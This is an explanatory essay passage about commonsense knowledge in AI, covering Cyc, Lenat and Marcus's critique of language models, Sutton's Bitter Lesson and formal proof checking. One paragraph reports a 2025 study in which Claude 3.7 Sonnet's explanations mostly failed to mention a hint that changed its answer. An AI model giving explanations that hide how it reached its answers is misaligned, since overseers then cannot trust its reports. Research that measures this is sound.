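As of 2026, developers have little reason to pay anyone for facts like "snow is cold". They buy hard problems and marking criteria from specialists, and they also pay for demonstrations of long professional tasks. They still collect comparisons where tact, humour or style matters, and they hire people to find ways of making a model misbehave before the public finds them.

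People also have to check the AI judges. A model that grades a million answers will apply any bias it has to all of them, and developers can detect the bias only by comparing some of its grades with careful human ones. These checks resemble the 2002 audit of Open Mind.

### Lenat and Marcus's case for Cyc

Lenat started Cyc partly because Eurisko, his earlier program for discovering new concepts, had relied on human judgement. Eurisko needed a person's help to make its discoveries, and Lenat concluded that machines needed common sense of their own, according to a *New York Times* account quoted in *Douglas B. Lenat*, a notice of his death (Erdem, 2023).

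In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models still lack reliable common sense. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of who believes what. A person can inspect Cyc's reasoning, whereas a language model's fluent explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

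Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models rather than replacing them. Cyc would catch a model's false statements and supply true ones for its training, while the model would draft new assertions for Cyc. In an obituary of Lenat, Marcus called Cyc "neither a success nor a failure". He thought language models often give only an illusion of common sense, because a change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

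The standard reply to Lenat and Marcus predates their paper. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that building human knowledge into programs helps at first but eventually loses to general methods that use more computing. The commonsense tests support his argument, since models went from near chance to human level on several of them without a hand-built knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus gave examples of what Cyc could do but reported no test comparing it with a language model on the same questions.

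Their point about explanations has held up better. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned using the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

Part of their plan for a partnership has also worked in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step. Everyday knowledge is harder to check this way, because rules such as "people love their children" have exceptions that nobody can list in full. Ordinary text must also be translated into CycL first, which Havasi and colleagues called a complex and difficult process in 2007. Language models have probably made the translation easier, but they have also made it less clear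 that a hand-checked store of facts would add anything. Outsiders cannot easily test whether it would, because Cyc is proprietary, which Marcus considered its biggest problem from an academic point of view.
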